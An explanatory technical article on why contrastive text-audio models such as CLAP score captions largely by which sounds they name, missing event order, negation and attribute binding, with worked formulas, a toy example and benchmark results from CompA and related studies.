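# Why contrastive text-audio models miss event order, negation, counts and attribute binding

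## How a contrastive model scores a caption against a recording

A contrastive text-audio model is a neural network that scores how well a written caption fits a sound recording. Most belong to the CLAP family (contrastive language-audio pretraining), which Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *CLAP* (2022). The model gives each caption a single number. Suppose that in a ten-second recording a dog barks and then a car passes. A good model would score "a dog barks, then a car passes" clearly higher than "a car passes, then a dog barks", which has the same words but is false. It would also give lower scores to "a dog barks and no car passes" and "two dogs bark, then a car passes". CLAP models mostly fail at this. Their scores depend on which sounds a caption mentions, and very little on how its words are arranged.

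Search tools for sound libraries rank recordings by this score. It can also be used to classify recordings without any labelled examples. Elizalde and colleagues compared each clip with sentences of the form "This is a sound of ..." and reached 82.6% accuracy on a set of 50 everyday sounds, against 81% for human listeners. Developers of text-to-audio generators report the score as an evaluation metric, and *Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) calls it the standard objective measure of how faithfully generated music follows its prompt. Some developers also train generators to raise the score. *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) lists sound separation and the filtering of training data as further uses. The score is a rough measure even when word order isn't being tested. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared it with listeners' ratings of 2,405 caption-recording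 pairs and found a rank correlation of about 0.28.

### Two encoders and one number

A CLAP model has one encoder for audio and another for text, and neither receives the other's input. The model compares the recording and the caption only after each encoder has turned its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers.

On the audio side, the original CLAP starts from a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. The grid goes into CNN14, a network that Kong, Cao and colleagues trained to tag sounds in 1.9 million clips (*PANNs*, 2019). Its layers compute a list of features for each short stretch of time. CNN14 then pools over time by adding each feature's average over the clip to its maximum. The result is 2,048 numbers, regardless of the clip's length.

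The average or maximum of a set of values doesn't depend on their order. A barking feature with values 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 over four stretches of a clip has an average of 0.425 and a maximum of 0.9, and so does one with values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8. After pooling, the features carry information about order only to the extent that earlier layers, which combine neighbouring moments, have already encoded it.

The text side has no such bottleneck at first. The original CLAP uses BERT, a language model that processes all the words along with their positions, so word order reaches the text encoder. CLAP then takes the 768 numbers that BERT computes at a marker in front of the sentence. Two learned projections map the audio's 2,048 numbers and the caption's 768 into a shared space of 1,024 dimensions.

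Later models use different components but keep the same basic design. In *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained LAION-CLAP, probably the most tested model of the family. It has different encoders and a shared 512-dimensional space, and its training data included a new collection of 633,526 caption-recording pairs. CLAP2, which Wijngaard and colleagues released in 2026, was trained on 365 million pairs and pools with a learned weighted average, but it still compresses each recording into one vector. An exception is *TACOS* (2025), which matches descriptions to short segments of the audio and produces embeddings as often as every 20 milliseconds.

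The CLAP score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

$$s(a,t)=\frac{a\cdot t}{\|a\|\,\|t\|}$$

Here $a$ is the recording's embedding and $t$ is the caption's. The product $a\cdot t$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $\|a\|$ and $\|t\|$ are their lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *AQAScore* (2026) gives the score in this form, and Takano and colleagues set negative values to zero.

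Training makes the score meaningful. The model receives a batch of $N$ recordings with their $N$ captions and computes the score of every recording against every caption, which gives $N$ correct pairs and $N^2-N$ wrong ones. The contrastive loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(a_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(a_j,t_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

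where $a_i$ and $t_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th recording and its own caption, $j$ runs over everything in the batch, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a small positive number that the model also learns. (Wu, Chen and colleagues print the formula without its leading minus sign, but the loss has to fall as the matches improve.) The left-hand fraction is the share of the total weight that recording $i$ gives to its own caption out of all $N$. The right-hand fraction does the same for caption $i$ and the $N$ recordings. Training adjusts both encoders to push these shares towards 1, at which point the loss is zero.

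The temperature sets how strongly a difference in cosine similarity affects the captions' relative weights. In CLAP2 it starts at 0.07. At that value, the right caption weighs about four times as much as its rival if its cosine similarity is 0.1 higher ($e^{0.1/0.07}\approx 4.2$), but only 15% more if it is 0.01 higher.

The smallest batch that Wu, Chen and colleagues used had 768 pairs of recordings and captions, which give 589,056 wrong combinations. Each wrong caption belongs to another recording and usually names other sounds. The batch almost never contains a copy of the right caption with the events in reverse order, so the loss seldom penalises a model that ignores order.

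### A toy example

A caption embedding that is simply the average of its word vectors shows what ignoring arrangement amounts to. All the numbers in this example are invented. Give every word four numbers, which stand for dog, car, bird and grammar:

- "dog" and "barks" are (1, 0, 0, 0)
- "car" and "passes" are (0, 1, 0, 0)
- "bird" and "sings" are (0, 0, 1, 0)
- "then" is (0, 0, 0, 0.2) and "no" is (0, 0, 0, 0.5)

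The recording of the dog and then the car has the embedding (1, 1, 0, 0). A recording of the dog alone has the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Caption | Average of its word vectors | Score with the dog-then-car recording | Score with the dog-only recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog barks then car passes | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.04) | 0.998 | 0.705 |
| car passes then dog barks | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.04) | 0.998 | 0.705 |
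| dog barks, no car passes | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.1) | 0.985 | 0.696 |
| dog barks then bird sings | (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.04) | 0.499 | 0.705 |

The two orders have the same average, so they get the same score against any recording. Replacing "then" with "no" lowers the score for the dog-then-car recording only from 0.998 to 0.985, although the caption is now false. A search for "dog barks, no car passes" would rank the recording with the car first, at 0.985, above the one without it, at 0.696. Replacing the car in the caption with a bird, however, halves the score. This is called bag-of-words scoring because it depends on which words the caption contains but not on their order.

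Real text encoders do not average word vectors, but swapping two words in a caption can still move its embedding very little. Cheng and Lerch took captions of 400 music recordings and swapped the two instruments in each, for example changing "the guitar enters before the piano" to "the piano enters before the guitar". They measured how far the embedding moved in four music-text models, using cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). The median move was between 0.007 and 0.030, depending on the model. A paraphrase moved the embedding farther, by 0.062 to 0.122, even though it kept the meaning and the swap did not. Captions of other recordings were 0.37 to 0.71 away.

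Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, found much the same for "no". In five versions of LAION-CLAP, a query containing "with no" and the name of a sound was about as similar to the same query containing "with" as to its own paraphrase. When they reduced the queries to bare lists of sound names, the similarity to the full query was still 0.82.

Averaging in the toy model destroys order completely, but a small change in a real embedding may still carry information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) showed this for CLIP, the image-text model on which CLAP's design is based. With pictures of two objects, CLIP's cosine similarity picked the right caption over one with swapped attributes 50% to 56% of the time. Yet a linear classifier given only the caption's embedding recovered which attribute went with which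 object almost without error, and one given only the image's embedding was right at least 95% of the time. Both embeddings contained the information, but the comparison between them made hardly any use of it. This evidence comes from images, and audio embeddings may keep less.

### What counts as blindness

A score is blind to a property such as event order if it hardly changes, or changes the wrong way, when a caption's meaning changes but the sounds it names do not. Blindness can be tested with minimal pairs, which are two captions or two recordings that differ only in the property in question. For a recording $a$, its true caption $c$ and a false caption $c'$ that names the same sounds, the gap is $s(a,c)-s(a,c')$. A score that captures the property gives a positive gap nearly every time, while a blind one gives gaps that scatter around zero or are mostly negative. In the toy example,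 the gap for order is exactly zero. The gap for the dog-only recording is negative, because the correct caption "dog barks, no car passes" scores 0.696 and the false caption "dog barks then car passes" scores 0.705.

Failing to recognise a sound is a different problem. A model that cannot tell a dog from a door will get captions about dogs wrong in any order. Kuan and Lee's results distinguish the two problems because they tested eight models on the same recordings with different kinds of question, each with four descriptions to choose from. On AudioCaps, a standard set of captioned clips, the models chose correctly 67% to 85% of the time when the right answer listed sounds that were present, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when it said that an absent sound was absent. Guessing would give 25% on either kind of question, and a model that could not recognise the sounds would get close to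 that on both. These models recognised the sounds well enough, but they scored the mention of an absent sound as if it were a claim that the sound was there.

The score also has the opposite fault of changing when a caption is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Selvakumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Do Audio-Language Models Understand Linguistic Variations?*, paraphrased the captions of five search benchmarks and measured recall at 10, the share of searches in which the right recording is among the first ten results. Recall fell by up to 16%. LAION-CLAP, for instance, went from 52.0% to 44.0% on Clotho, another standard captioned set. Replacing the words for sounds with synonyms caused most of the drop. Their remedy, RobustCLAP, continues LAION-CLAP's training with two paraphrases of every caption, one that rearranges the sentence and one that also changes the vocabulary. It rewards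 the model for keeping both close to the original caption and to the recording. RobustCLAP scored 57.3% on the original Clotho captions and 53.5% on the paraphrases. This training makes the score steadier under rewording, but it does not train the model to tell a true caption from a false one with the same words.

Woo, Kong and colleagues (*CORA*, September 2026) rewrote captions as commands, questions, indirect requests, key phrases and statements, and tracked the same recording's rank across 66,100 comparisons. How far a caption's embedding moved barely correlated with how many places the recording dropped (0.084). The decrease in the recording's score lead over its closest competitor correlated much more strongly with the drop (0.615), partly because lead and rank come from the same scores. With RobustCLAP, recordings still dropped 9.4 places on average.

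One model can therefore have both faults. The music-text models do, by Cheng and Lerch's distances, because their text embeddings move more when a word is replaced with a synonym than when a swap makes the caption false.

### How the tests work

Most of the evidence comes from two test formats. In caption choice, the model receives one recording and must score the right caption above the wrong one, $s(a,c)>s(a,c')$. In recording choice, it receives one caption and must score the right recording above the wrong one, $s(a,c)>s(a',c)$. Random guessing would be right half the time in either format.

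A model that favours likely phrases can do well on single caption choices without using the audio. Cheng and Lerch point out, for example, that "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" is a likelier phrase than "a clean guitar and a distorted piano". *CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) removes this advantage by using two recordings and two captions in each item. The model gets credit for caption choice only if it picks correctly for both recordings, so always preferring the same caption gets no credit. Recording choice is scored in the same way, and a group score requires all four comparisons to be correct.

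| Test | What the model must get right | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Caption choice, two captions | one comparison | 50% |
| Caption choice, four captions | the right one on top | 25% |
| Recording choice, two recordings | one comparison | 50% |
| Paired caption choice or paired recording choice | two comparisons | 25% |
| Group score | all four comparisons | about 17% |
| Recall at 10 among 1,045 recordings | the right one in the first ten | about 1% |

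Chance levels differ so much that a percentage means little on its own. A score of 30% is poor for a single caption choice but slightly better than guessing for a paired one. Small tests are also noisy. With 400 two-way choices, guessing scores between about 45% and 55% nineteen times in twenty.

Recall at k, the usual measure for sound search, is the least informative about how sounds are arranged. The table's 1,045 recordings match the size of Clotho's test set as described in *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language* (Wu, Nieto and colleagues, 2023). A recall at 10 of around 50% on that many recordings is about fifty times better than chance. A model can reach that score by matching sounds to their names, since the collection rarely holds a second recording with the same sounds in another order. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in Clotho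 and AudioCaps into nonsense and searched again with CLAP. Recall at 1 dropped by 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and recall at 10 by 0.03. They also found that most of the test recordings contain only one sound event, so a model can't get the order wrong.

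## Event order: swapping "before" and "after"

"A dog barks, then a car passes" describes one sound following another, while "A dog barks as a car passes" describes overlapping sounds. The order in which a caption mentions sounds can differ from the order in which they occur. For example, "A car passes after a dog barks" mentions the car first, but the dog barks first.

| Caption | Named first | Heard first |
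|---|---|---|
| A dog barks before a car passes | dog | dog |
| A car passes after a dog barks | car | dog |
| A car passes before a dog barks | car | car |
| A dog barks after a car passes | dog | car |

"A before B" and "B after A" mean the same thing, so a good model should give them nearly the same score. This complicates testing, because rearranging a caption doesn't always make it false. Swapping the clauses in "A before B" reverses the meaning, and so does replacing "before" with "after", but doing both restores the original meaning. Swapping clauses also doesn't change the meaning when the sounds are simultaneous, since "a car passes as a dog barks" is true whenever "a dog barks as a car passes" is. A test of simultaneity has to change the connecting word instead, for example from "as" to "then".

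A model can also pass one kind of test without using the connecting words, by giving a high score whenever the sounds occur in the order the caption names them. When the false caption swaps the clauses, this model would always pick the true caption if the connecting word is "before" and always pick the false one if it is "after". When the false caption changes only the connecting word, the model could not tell which caption is true. The next table shows how often three idealised scoring methods would pick the true caption.

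| What the score depends on | Clauses swapped around "before" | Clauses swapped around "after" | "Before" and "after" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only which sounds the caption names | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The order in which the caption names them | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| What the caption means | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Then" and "followed by" work like "before", since the sound that comes first in the caption also comes first in the recording.

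Pooling audio features over time hides whether sounds overlap, as well as their order. Suppose a dog barks in the first half of a clip. A car feature with values 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8 over time means the car passes after the barking, while 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 means it passes during the barking. Both sequences have the same average and maximum.

### The 2023 experiments

Wu, Nieto and colleagues were the first to show in detail that text-audio models ignore event order. Their baseline followed the best entries in a 2022 public competition on sound search. It uses an audio encoder from the PANNs family, which pools over time, and a small projection network that turns the result into 1,024 numbers. RoBERTa-Large, an improved relative of BERT, encodes the captions. They trained the baseline on 123,000 pairs from four collections of captioned audio. A stronger text encoder improved search only a little, with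 recall at 10 on AudioCaps rising from 0.786 with the smallest version of BERT to 0.798 with RoBERTa-Large.

The first experiment tested whether the model needs full sentences by training it on captions stripped of everything except nouns and verbs. One caption became "Vehicle passing forest road birds chirp background", losing the "as" that had made its two events simultaneous. The test captions were left intact. On AudioCaps, recall at 10 was 0.796 after this training and 0.798 after training on full sentences. Training on the stripped captions gave better results on Clotho (0.524 against 0.505) and on a newer Clotho test set (0.506 against 0.477).

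Connecting words such as "before" and "then" therefore made no measurable difference to ordinary search. The experiment is weaker evidence about word order, because the remaining nouns and verbs stayed in their original order. Some information about sequence probably survived too, since "followed" is a verb and "followed by" was the most common of the four order phrases that Wu and colleagues counted in the training captions.

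A test of simultaneity replaced "as" with "then" in 1,640 test captions and "then" with "as" in 1,205. Each altered caption was used to search for its original recording among recordings whose captions had contained the same connecting word. Recall at 10 went from 0.822 to 0.819 for the "as" captions and from 0.863 to 0.844 for the "then" captions. The test is lenient because an altered caption could match the right recording less well and still leave it in the top ten. The results therefore show that the change rarely matters to a search, but not that the match score stays the same.

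Wu and colleagues used a stricter test for event order. They took the test captions that contained "before", "after", "then" or "followed by" and swapped the clauses on either side, so "two cars drive past before a distant semi truck honks" became "a distant semi truck honks before two cars drive past". They then measured recall at 1, and the pooled baseline found the right recording marginally more often with the swapped captions than with the correct ones.

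They compared it with a version designed to keep track of time. This version replaces pooling and projection with a small Transformer, a network in which each position in a sequence can draw on all the others. The audio encoder processes the recording one second at a time, and the Transformer combines the resulting vectors and their positions into a single embedding. A second Transformer does the same for the words of the caption. This version lost 27 points of recall at 1 when the clauses were in the wrong order, so its score does depend on order.

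The drop doesn't show that the Transformer version had learned what "before" and "after" mean. Of the roughly 2,770 captions in the test, only 105 contained "after". Nearly all the others name the sounds in the order they occur, so a model that relied only on the order of naming would also have shown a sharp drop.

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues took 176 captions, half with "before" and half with "after", exchanged the two words, and counted how often the recording's embedding was closer to the true caption than to the false one. The baseline was right about 50% of the time and the Transformer version 55%. With 176 choices, guessing would score between about 43% and 57% nineteen times in twenty, so even 55% is compatible with guessing. A model that relied on the order in which a caption names the sounds would show this near-guessing result when the connectives are exchanged and a large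 loss when the clauses are swapped. Wu and colleagues don't draw this distinction. They suspected that there were too few examples, since "before" occurred in only 1,036 of the training captions and "after" in 1,071.

### Adding 50,000 examples

To make up for the shortage, they generated new pairs from the AudioCaps training set. They picked two captions at random, joined them with "before" or "after", and spliced the two recordings in the order the new caption described, with a one-second cross-fade. For "A after B", recording B came first. The 50,000 spliced pairs gave the model about 25 times as many examples of the two words as it had previously.

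| Version and training data | Right choice between "before" and "after" | Recall at 10, AudioCaps | Recall at 10, Clotho | Recall at 10, Clotho 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline, original data | about 50% | 0.798 | 0.505 | 0.477 |
| Pooled baseline, spliced pairs added | 51% | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Transformer, original data | 55% | 0.685 | 0.414 | 0.393 |
| Transformer, spliced pairs added | about 68% | 0.730 | 0.425 | 0.405 |

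The Transformer version gained 13 points on the caption choice, putting it well above chance. The order in which the sounds are named can't explain this gain, because it is the same in both captions. The model must have learned something about the words "before" and "after", although it still chose wrongly about one time in three. The baseline was trained on the same examples but showed no detectable improvement on the test.

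Wu and colleagues conclude that the baseline has an inherent limitation, and their results support a version of that claim. Only the combination of the Transformer and the spliced pairs worked. The pairs alone didn't help the pooled model, and the Transformer alone did no better than chance.

However, the experiment doesn't show that pooling caused the failure. The two versions differ in how they summarise the audio, how they summarise the caption, and whether the audio encoder receives the whole clip or separate one-second pieces. Wu and colleagues tested no version with just one of these changes. The failure to learn order from 50,000 pairs also doesn't prove that a pooled model could never learn it, since the model's earlier layers combine neighbouring moments and could in principle pass on information about their order.

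The Transformer version compresses each recording into a single embedding and scores its similarity to the caption, like any other CLAP-style model. A single vector can therefore carry at least some usable information about order, which makes it a less likely cause of the failure. The spliced pairs included no deliberately reversed captions as wrong answers, so the improvement came from better examples and a different architecture under the ordinary contrastive loss.

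### Why AudioCaps and Clotho conceal the fault

The Transformer trained with the spliced pairs was the only one of the four models that could tell "before" from "after", but its recall on AudioCaps was six points below that of the baseline with the same data. A developer choosing by search results alone would have rejected it. To explain the lower recall, Wu and colleagues suggest that the Transformer may need still more training data, which fits the rise in its recall from 0.685 to 0.730. They also suggest that few test captions contain words for order, so using those words does little to improve a model's recall.

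Their own counts only partly support the second reason. "Before" and "after" are rare, appearing in 1.8% and 1.0% of the test captions. But "then" appears in 11.7% and "followed by" in 12.4%, so roughly a quarter of the captions state a sequence. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-text Retrieval in Context*, gave a much lower estimate. They found temporal adverbials in only a small fraction of AudioCaps and Clotho captions, and reported that 94% of those words conveyed no distinct sequence, as in "A woman talks nearby as water pours". The two counts are hard to reconcile, and they probably differ because each group included different words.

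The lack of recordings with the same sounds in reverse order probably matters more than the wording of the captions. If a collection has no such recordings, the names of the sounds are enough to find the right clip.

Recall at 10 would rarely detect that a model ignores event order, even if the collection included a copy of the right recording with its two sounds swapped. The model would give both versions nearly the same score and rank them next to each other, so the right one would drop out of the first ten only if the pair landed in tenth and eleventh place. Recall at 1 would fall by about half, because the model would rank the wrong version first about half the time. Standard collections contain hardly any such pairs, so neither figure is much use for detecting the fault.

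*SCLAP* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) shows the same insensitivity, since its model has better information about time but is no better at search. During training, the model compares audio and captions as sequences instead of as pooled vectors. It assigns a weight to every short frame of audio and every word piece in the caption, then pairs frames with word pieces from left to right until all the weight is used. The score is the average similarity of the paired items.

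For example, suppose a recording has two frames of a dog followed by two of a car, all weighted equally, and a caption is reduced to two equally weighted words. The procedure pairs the first half of the recording with the first word and the second half with the second word. Every frame then matches its paired word if the caption is "dog, car", but none does if it is "car, dog".

This again rewards captions that name events in the order they occur. "A car passes after a dog barks" is true of the same recording, but the left-to-right pairing would match "car" with the barking. Kaloga and Kodrasi acknowledge that captions may mention events in any order. The model can partly avoid the problem by giving some words or frames a weight close to zero, which removes them from the comparison.

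Kaloga and Kodrasi trained this model and an ordinary CLAP model on the same data. The new model was better at locating sounds in time, scoring 76.1 against 72.4 on a standard measure of how well a model separates the moments that contain a sound from those that don't. Recall at 10 on Clotho was 60.4% with the left-to-right comparison and 60.5% with ordinary CLAP. A variant that uses the learned weights to pool each side into one vector, which takes less computation, reached 60.8%. These differences are within the variation between training runs. The results show that a model can gain information about when sounds occur without any visible effect on Clotho search. Kaloga and Kodrasi didn't test whether the model can tell "before" from "after".

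Other researchers now report event order separately from recall. *Enhancing Audio-Language Models through Self-Supervised Post-Training with Text-Audio Pairs* (2024) adds a set of temporal tests to its recall figures because recall doesn't fully capture temporal understanding. *ReasonAudio* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes AudioCaps and Clotho as mainly tests of semantic matching.

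### Order tests on newer models

The cleanest test of event order so far comes from music. Cheng and Lerch used songs with a separate track for each instrument. From each song they made two ten-second mixes of the same two instruments, silencing a different instrument for the first five seconds of each, so that the mixes differ only in which instrument enters first. They wrote two captions for each pair of mixes, "A enters before B" and "B enters before A", each true of only one mix. A model chooses between the captions for each of the 600 mixes in the 300 pairs, and if it always prefers the same caption within a pair, it scores no more than 50%.

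| Model | Right caption chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP, music version | 50.8% | 46.8% to 54.8% |
| MS-CLAP 2023 | 53.8% | 49.8% to 57.8% |
| MuQ-MuLan | 49.7% | 45.7% to 53.7% |
| CLaMP 3 | 52.7% | 48.7% to 56.6% |

All four intervals include 50%. MuQ-MuLan and CLaMP 3, both from papers published in 2025, did no better than the older models. LAION-CLAP's audio encoder is a transformer, so including a transformer in the model is evidently not enough to capture event order.

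This test is also easier than swapping "before" and "after", because the true caption always names the instruments in the order they enter. A model could get full marks by matching the two orders, without understanding the word "before", but the models failed to match them.

Mirrored recordings control for a model's preference for certain phrasings, which can skew its score regardless of the audio. Cheng and Lerch also tested caption choice on 137 unaltered recordings, for which only one of the two orders was ever correct. MuQ-MuLan picked the right order 38.3% of the time, significantly below chance. Such a preference could explain this result. On the mirrored mixes, where any such preference cancels out, the model's accuracy was at chance.

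The mirrored test only tests which instrument starts first, since both play together for the second half of the clip. Silencing a track may also create mixes unlike anything in the training data. Cheng and Lerch did not check separately whether the models recognise the two instruments in each mix, so a failure to recognise them may account for part of the result.

Newer evidence on everyday sounds comes from less controlled material but is consistent with the earlier findings. On CompA's order items, guessing gets 25% of the paired caption choices right. *AQAScore* reports 15% to 22% for five versions of LAION-CLAP, and *ELSA* (Suzuki, Tokura and colleagues, 2026) reports 25% for Human-CLAP, a 2025 model that Takano and colleagues adapted to listeners' judgements. In ReasonAudio, CLAP ranked a correct recording first for 3.5% of the queries about order.

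Suzuki and colleagues also compared scores with listeners' ratings of generated audio. The listeners had rated separately whether a clip contained the sounds in the prompt and whether the sounds came in the right order. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | Agreement on which sounds are present | Agreement on their order |
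|---|---|---|
| MS-CLAP | 0.115 | 0.053 |
| LAION-CLAP | 0.129 | 0.102 |
| Human-CLAP | 0.207 | 0.101 |

Human-CLAP's scores match the listeners' judgments of which sounds are present considerably better than LAION-CLAP's do, but they match judgments of the sounds' order no better. Adapting a model to human ratings evidently doesn't necessarily make it more sensitive to order.

Even the agreement of about 0.1 probably overstates how well these scores reflect order. A listener can hardly rate a clip highly for order if a sound from the prompt is missing, so a score that detects only missing sounds will also correlate with order ratings. Suzuki and colleagues' own metric, for example, splits the prompt into separate events, isolates the matching sound for each one and compares each pair. They acknowledge that it does not explicitly model the order of the events, yet its agreement with the order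 ratings is 0.139, higher than that of any of the three CLAP scores.

It is not yet clear how well CLAP2, the largest recent release (November 2026), captures event order. Its audio encoder is a transformer that encodes each patch's position in time, and many of its training captions are detailed machine-written descriptions that average 29 words. Both features might help with order. However, CLAP2 still uses the ordinary contrastive loss, without reversed captions as wrong answers.

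Wijngaard and colleagues evaluated CLAP2 on three broad collections of tasks. On the main one, MAEB, its largest version averaged 53.6%, compared with 35.2% for LAION-CLAP. That average covers classification, clustering, matching and search, with no separate score for event order, so CLAP2 could score 18 points higher without being any better at distinguishing "before" from "after". Other researchers can now test this, because Wijngaard and colleagues have released the trained models, and Cheng and Lerch have released the captions and code for their mirrored test.

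## Attribute binding: which sound has which property

"A baby laughs while a woman cries" and "a woman laughs while a baby cries" contain the same words but describe different recordings. Both recordings contain a laugh, a cry, a baby's voice and a woman's voice, and differ only in who makes which sound. Attribute binding means linking each property in a caption to the sound it describes. The property can be a sound's source, as here, or its timbre, its direction or its role in a piece of music.

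Binding is a separate ability from recognising sounds or properties:

| Ability | Question it answers | Does the answer differ between the two recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a sound | Is someone laughing? | No |
| Recognising a property | Is there a baby's voice? | No |
| Binding | Is it the baby who is laughing? | Yes |

A model with four separate detectors, for laughter, crying, babies and women, would give the same four positive results for both recordings, however accurate the detectors were. To tell the recordings apart, it needs features for combinations, such as a baby's laugh. Timing can help, because a voice and a laugh that start and stop together probably belong together. It helps less when the sounds overlap, as "while" implies here. The audio encoder must then rely on other cues, such as pitch.

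CLAP's audio embeddings contain information about properties of sound. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho, 2026) varied the reverberation and loudness of noise, speech and music and tried to predict both from LAION-CLAP's embeddings. A weighted sum of the 512 numbers in each embedding accounted for 67% to 95% of the variation in reverberation time and 76% to 99% of the variation in loudness, depending on the material. But each property is a single value for the whole clip, and an embedding that contains information about a recording's overall loudness may not contain information about whether the guitar or the piano is louder.

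Audio language models, which take sound as input and answer in text, can also do well at recognition and worse at binding, or the reverse. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*, gave four of these models recordings of two utterances in a row. On one set of recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni named the speaker's gender correctly for 95.4% of the utterances, but when asked which utterance had a given gender, it was right only 76.7% of the time. Guessing gives 50% on both tasks. The same model named emotions correctly 35.5% of the time, little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, but it correctly picked the utterance with a given emotion 72.7% of the time. Another model, MiniCPM-o, had only a small gap for gender, scoring 99.4% at naming it and 94.8% at picking the utterance.

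The gender results show that a model can name a property reliably and still often fail to find the sound that has it. They don't fully separate recognition from binding, because naming two genders in the right order already requires linking each to an utterance.

### The CompA benchmark

The CompA benchmark (Ghosh et al., ICLR 2024) has 400 items that test order and 200 that test attributes. A basic item has two recordings containing the same kinds of sound and two captions containing the same words.

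The order recordings come from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips, and only from the part whose labels give the start and end of each sound. Annotators searched for pairs of clips in which the same two sounds occur in opposite order, extracted the relevant segments and wrote the captions. One item pairs "The growl of a tiger succeeded by human conversation" with its reverse. For 100 of the 400 items, they added a third recording, in which the two sounds occur at the same time, and a caption for it, such as "The growl of a tiger amidst human conversation".

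For the attribute items, CompA's creators kept only clips where swapping the attributes would still describe a realistic situation. They then searched by hand for a clip of the swapped situation and, if they found none, generated one with WavJourney, a system that composes audio from text. The paper's main text describes the attribute recordings as synthetic, but its appendix puts the synthetic share at about 25%. The appendix is probably right, because a quarter of the 400 attribute recordings is 100 of the benchmark's 1,300, or about 8%, which is consistent with the paper's statement that more than 90% of CompA's recordings come from AudioSet.

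Some attribute items are clear, such as the one that pairs "A crowd cheers and a man speaks" with "A crowd speaks and a man cheers". Others are doubtful, such as the one that changes "Police siren blares amid general town noise" to "Police noise blares amid general town siren". It is hard to imagine a recording that fits the second caption but not the first.

By the paper's counts, about two thirds of the sounds in the attribute set are speech or other human sounds, compared with one third in the order set. Many items therefore require a model to tell one human voice from another. CompA doesn't test that ability separately, so some of the failures may come from poor voice recognition rather than poor binding.

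### Three scores and their chance levels

Ghosh and colleagues borrowed their scoring from a test of image-text models, which Thrush, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Winoground* (2022). Call the recordings $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their correct captions $c_1$ and $c_2$. The text score is the share of items for which the model makes both caption choices correctly:

$$s(a_1,c_1)>s(a_1,c_2)\quad\text{and}\quad s(a_2,c_2)>s(a_2,c_1)$$

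The audio score is the share for which it makes both recording choices correctly:

$$s(a_1,c_1)>s(a_2,c_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(a_2,c_2)>s(a_1,c_2)$$

The group score counts only items that satisfy all four inequalities.

The chance levels assume that the four similarity scores are independent random numbers. The two comparisons in the text score share none of these numbers, so each is independently correct half the time, and the chance level is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. The audio score has the same chance level for the same reason.

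The group score's chance level is $\tfrac16$, or 16.7%. An item counts as correct if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. At chance, any two of the four scores are equally likely to be the highest two, and only one of the six possible pairs is right. The chance level isn't $\tfrac1{16}$ because the four comparisons share the same four scores, so they aren't independent.

For the order set, Ghosh and colleagues give a chance level of 19.7% for the text and audio scores. They don't explain the figure, but the 100 items with three recordings account for it. In these items a model has to choose correctly among three captions for each of three recordings, which random scores achieve with a probability of $(\tfrac13)^3=\tfrac1{27}$. The average over the whole set is

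$$\frac{300\times\frac14+100\times\frac1{27}}{400}\approx 0.197$$

The paper gives 16.7% as the chance level for the group score on order, but this is correct only for items with two recordings. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, prove that with $k$ recordings and $k$ captions the chance level is $(k-1)!/(2k-1)!$, which is $\tfrac16$ for two and $\tfrac1{60}$ for three. If Ghosh and colleagues scored the larger items the same way, chance on the whole order set is about 12.9%.

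### How people and models scored

Ghosh and colleagues tested people and four models. Two of the models, MMT and ML-ACT, are text-audio search models that predate CLAP or use a different design. The other two are Microsoft's CLAP and LAION-CLAP. The table gives the results in per cent and the chance levels they reported.

| | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attributes: text | Attributes: audio | Attributes: group |
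|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 |
| Chance | 19.7 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| MMT | 19.9 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| ML-ACT | 21.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Microsoft's CLAP | 22.8 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 33.3 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| LAION-CLAP | 24.0 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 34.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |

People score lower on attributes, which fits the impression that some of those items are unclear. Still, their group scores are nearly as high as their text and audio scores, so when they get one part of an item right, they usually get all of it right. LAION-CLAP gets the text part right on about a third of the attribute items but the whole item right on only one in twenty.

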